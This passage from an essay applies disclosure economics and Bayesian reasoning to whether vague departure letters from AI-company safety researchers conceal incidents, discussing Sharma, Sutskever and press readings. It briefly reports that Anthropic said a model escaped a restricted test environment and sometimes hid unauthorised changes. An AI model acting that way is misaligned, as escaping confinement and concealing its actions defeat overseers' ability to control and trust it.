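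A company has the opposite interest, so its silence would be a bad sign about safety. If it could freely publish the results of a safety test but didn't, readers should suspect that the model did badly.

The result depends on disclosure being free, and for departing researchers it isn't. Suppose the inspection report costs each car seller 10. A seller will show it only if the car's quality, minus the cost, is more than buyers offer silent sellers. If everyone with a car below some quality *q* keeps quiet, buyers offer them *q*/2 on average. The seller at the boundary is indifferent when

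*q* − 10 = *q*/2

so *q* is 20. Sellers with cars worth less than 20 stay silent, and buyers can no longer tell a car worth 19 from one worth nothing. With a cost of 30, the boundary rises to 60. Robert Verrecchia analysed costs of this kind in 1983, for managers deciding what to tell investors.

For a critic, the scale measures how damaging an incident is to the company. Disclosing the incident might lead to a lawsuit, a lost friendship or less access to the next model. If the critic's loss from disclosing is 30, readers can conclude only that a vague critic doesn't know of anything worse than 60.

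The reassuring result that the worst incidents would still come out assumes that revealing any incident does the critic the same harm. In practice, a more serious incident may involve more closely guarded information and a company more determined to defend itself. If the harm were always 60 percent of the value of revealing the incident, a critic with the worst possible incident would gain only 40 by publishing. That is less than the 50 readers would assume if everyone stayed silent, so nobody would publish anything.

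Readers must also be able to check what someone discloses. When Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing, outsiders had no inspection report to consult. A researcher who expects a flat denial gains less from being specific.

Finally, readers need to know that the silent person has something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if buyers aren't sure whether a seller has an inspection report, sellers with bad reports can stay silent and pass for sellers who never had one. Outsiders rarely know what a departing researcher witnessed. Sharma is an exception because his footnote about the two internal documents showed that he had more to say.

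### How much vagueness should change the odds

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a vague statement hides an incident, if we know how often people are vague when there was an incident and when there wasn't. Nobody knows these rates for departure statements, so all the probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose that 20 percent of the people who publish a critical departure statement know of a serious incident. Half of the statements by people who don't know of one are vague. The other half are specific about something else, as Hitzig was about advertising. If *v* is the chance that someone who does know of an incident writes a vague statement, then the chance that a vague statement has an incident behind it is

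0.2*v* / (0.2*v* + 0.8 × 0.5)

It may be easier to imagine 1,000 statements. In 200 cases the author knows of an incident, and in 800 the author doesn't.

| Chance that someone who knows of an incident is vague | Vague statements with an incident | Vague statements without one | Chance that a vague statement has an incident behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 400 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 120 | 400 | 23% |
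| 0.9 | 180 | 400 | 31% |

In the top row, most people who know of an incident describe it, so a vague statement lowers the probability that an incident occurred. In the middle row, a vague statement barely changes that probability. Even if everyone who knew of an incident were vague, the probability after a vague statement would be only 33 percent.

Several things push a case towards 0.9:

- The incident is confidential, and the author takes that duty seriously.
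- The details could help an attacker.
- The author needs the company's cooperation in future, or owns shares that it can cancel.
- The author has reported the incident privately to a regulator and sees less need to publish it.

A case moves towards 0.2 if the author has little to lose, has evidence that outsiders can check, or answers a reporter's questions. Coxon's case belongs near 0.2, though he still had a confidentiality duty. Sharma's belongs nearer 0.9, because he had worked on defences against bioterrorism and said that confidentiality was holding him back.

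The starting figure of 20 percent should also vary from person to person. Sharma's job gave him a better view of dangerous capabilities than most employees had, but Anthropic told CNN that he wasn't the head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. Headlines that called him the company's safety lead made him seem more likely to have known about any serious failure.

The assumption about people with no incident to hide matters at least as much. If 80 percent of them were vague, the bottom row would fall from 31 to 22 percent, and readers would learn almost nothing from vagueness. If only 10 percent were vague, the bottom row would rise to 69 percent. Of these two assumptions, 80 percent seems closer to the truth, since almost three in ten people in ordinary jobs gave no reason when they resigned.

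Further evidence can easily outweigh the vagueness. In the middle row, suppose 10 percent of the vague authors who know of an incident would tell a reporter they had seen no safety compromise, and 50 percent of those who don't know of one would say the same. Then 12 of the authors who say this know of an incident and 200 don't, so the chance that such an author knows of one falls from 23 percent to about 6 percent. Coxon's remark to Axios should lower suspicion of a hidden incident at Anthropic in roughly this way.

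Several vague statements from people leaving the same company can also be stronger evidence of an incident than one. If three authors might all know of the same incident, and each decides independently how to write, the middle row's 23 percent rises to about 30. But departing colleagues often talk to each other and read each other's farewells, so three statements usually raise the figure by less.

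### How the press read the departures

Platformer predicted that the June 2024 open letter would be a Rorschach test. People who already believed AI threatened humanity would take it as evidence that insiders agreed, and sceptics would see another warning without proof.

Platformer also offered an explanation of that year's departures from OpenAI that didn't require a hidden incident. It described a pattern it had observed at technology companies, which hire idealistic people to build safeguards, support them for a while, and then lose interest as commercial pressure grows. Some of those people speak out, and the company then dissolves their team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. If OpenAI was following this pattern, its safety staff had good reason to leave but might have struggled to say exactly when things went wrong.

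Readers of Sharma's February 2026 letter were just as divided. Landymore called it "painfully devoid of specifics" but thought it hinted at internal tensions over safety. He also warned that such letters are often advertisements for the person leaving or for a new start-up, though Sharma's plan to study poetry didn't fit this well. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter as "extreme vagueposting". PC Gamer saw an "incendiary implication" that Anthropic was departing from its principles to compete, but also suggested that Sharma's stock might have just vested.

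PC Gamer also quoted someone on X who jokingly called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". If the joke is partly true, later authors may sound ominous partly because they borrowed the tone of earlier letters, which weakens the case that they are concealing an incident.

Some reports made the letter more specific than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) changed Sharma's ambiguous "we" to "the safety team", in a sentence that also cited concerns about bioterrorism. This made the pressures seem to come from managers. Sharma had mentioned bioterrorism when listing his achievements, and bioweapons as one of many dangers in the world, but he connected neither to the pressures.

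The press also treated the timing as a clue. CNN described Sharma and Hitzig as part of a "wave" of people raising the alarm, in an article that also covered two co-founders of Musk's xAI who had left without any clear reason. *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?* (Manthorpe, 2026) noted that many readers took Sharma to mean that the existential risk from AI was growing, but found that the departures had little in common. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher, told Manthorpe that the wave was partly illusory, because resignations from AI companies had become more newsworthy and so people noticed more clusters. But he also thought that arguments within the companies might be driving more people out.

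The boldest reading of Sharma's letter comes from an unsigned blog post, *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*. It argues that Sharma had seen an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and that he made his letter "cryptic enough to comply and specific enough to signal". Anthropic reported that in tests the model had escaped from a restricted environment and had sometimes hidden unauthorised changes. The post concludes that the letter was a precise warning about this model.

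The timeline in the post doesn't support that conclusion. Its author dates the model's internal deployment to 24 February, about two weeks after Sharma resigned. Sharma could have seen an earlier version, but the author offers no evidence that he did. Sharma also wrote that he had seen the difficulty of living by one's values throughout his time at Anthropic, which began in 2023. The post is unreliable on other matters too. Its author writes that Anthropic's stock "ticked upward" that February, nine months before the company listed any shares.

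A better candidate is Anthropic's decision, announced about two weeks after the letter, to drop its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company must have discussed the change internally before announcing it, perhaps while Sharma was still there. Those discussions would fit the letter's phrase "pressures to set aside what matters most" well.

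Sharma doesn't seem to have made this connection himself, however, and a good fit is weak evidence when the description is so broad. The compromises that The Decoder listed also fit. A large AI company makes a controversial decision every few weeks, so soon after a vague resignation there will nearly always be one that seems to explain it.

### What came out later

Later testimony is a better check than a guess based on timing. Sutskever's farewell to OpenAI in May 2024 mentioned no problem, but on 1 October 2025 he had to answer questions about that period under oath, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman.

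CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reports that Sutskever admitted writing detailed memos to the board's independent directors before they fired Altman. He had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, and had recommended firing him. He sent the 52-page memo about Altman in a disappearing email because he feared it might leak, and wrote a similar memo about Brockman. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the court in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering the evidence.

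In his farewell six months after Altman's firing, Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI under Altman and Brockman. He mentioned no complaint, although he had had a serious one. He may have changed his mind by then, since he regretted his part in the firing and had signed a letter supporting Altman's return.

The testimony also gives little support to the opposite argument. Sutskever's memo drew on many small pieces of evidence and was mainly about how Altman treated other executives. Many of the people online who kept asking "What did Ilya see?" after the firing had imagined a frightening technical breakthrough. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had left OpenAI, he answered that he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better, which matches the reason he gave in his farewell.

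One part of the memo came closer to a safety incident. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Kwon thought of the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. The dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo. In the deposition, Sutskever said he had heard this from Murati and had never asked Kwon. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the board. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. Someone who knows of an incident only from a colleague has an honest reason to describe it vaguely or leave it out.

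The board's explanation for firing Altman is a closer parallel to a vague departure statement, because it signalled a problem. In November 2023 the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, and gave no example. Critics complained that the phrase could mean almost anything. Toner's testimony two and a half years later suggests that it was a fair summary of what the directors believed, and that they had no single dramatic incident to reveal.

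Kokotajlo first said he had lost confidence and only later spoke about Bing. His case shows that a general loss of trust and a specific complaint can go together. He could have lost confidence for many reasons and still have known of one event worth reporting.

There is much less to check in Sharma's case. According to *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*, someone on X asked him three days after his letter how bad things were, and he replied with a cartoon of a dog drinking coffee in a burning room. The reply suggests he was gloomy about AI, which readers already knew. He doesn't seem to have described an incident since.

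That silence should lower the odds of an incident only slightly, because he had announced a period of quiet and nobody has reported that Anthropic released him from his confidentiality agreements. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance (another invented number) that he would have described an incident publicly by December 2026 if he knew of one. Ten months without a disclosure would then lower the middle estimate from 23 percent to about 19 percent.
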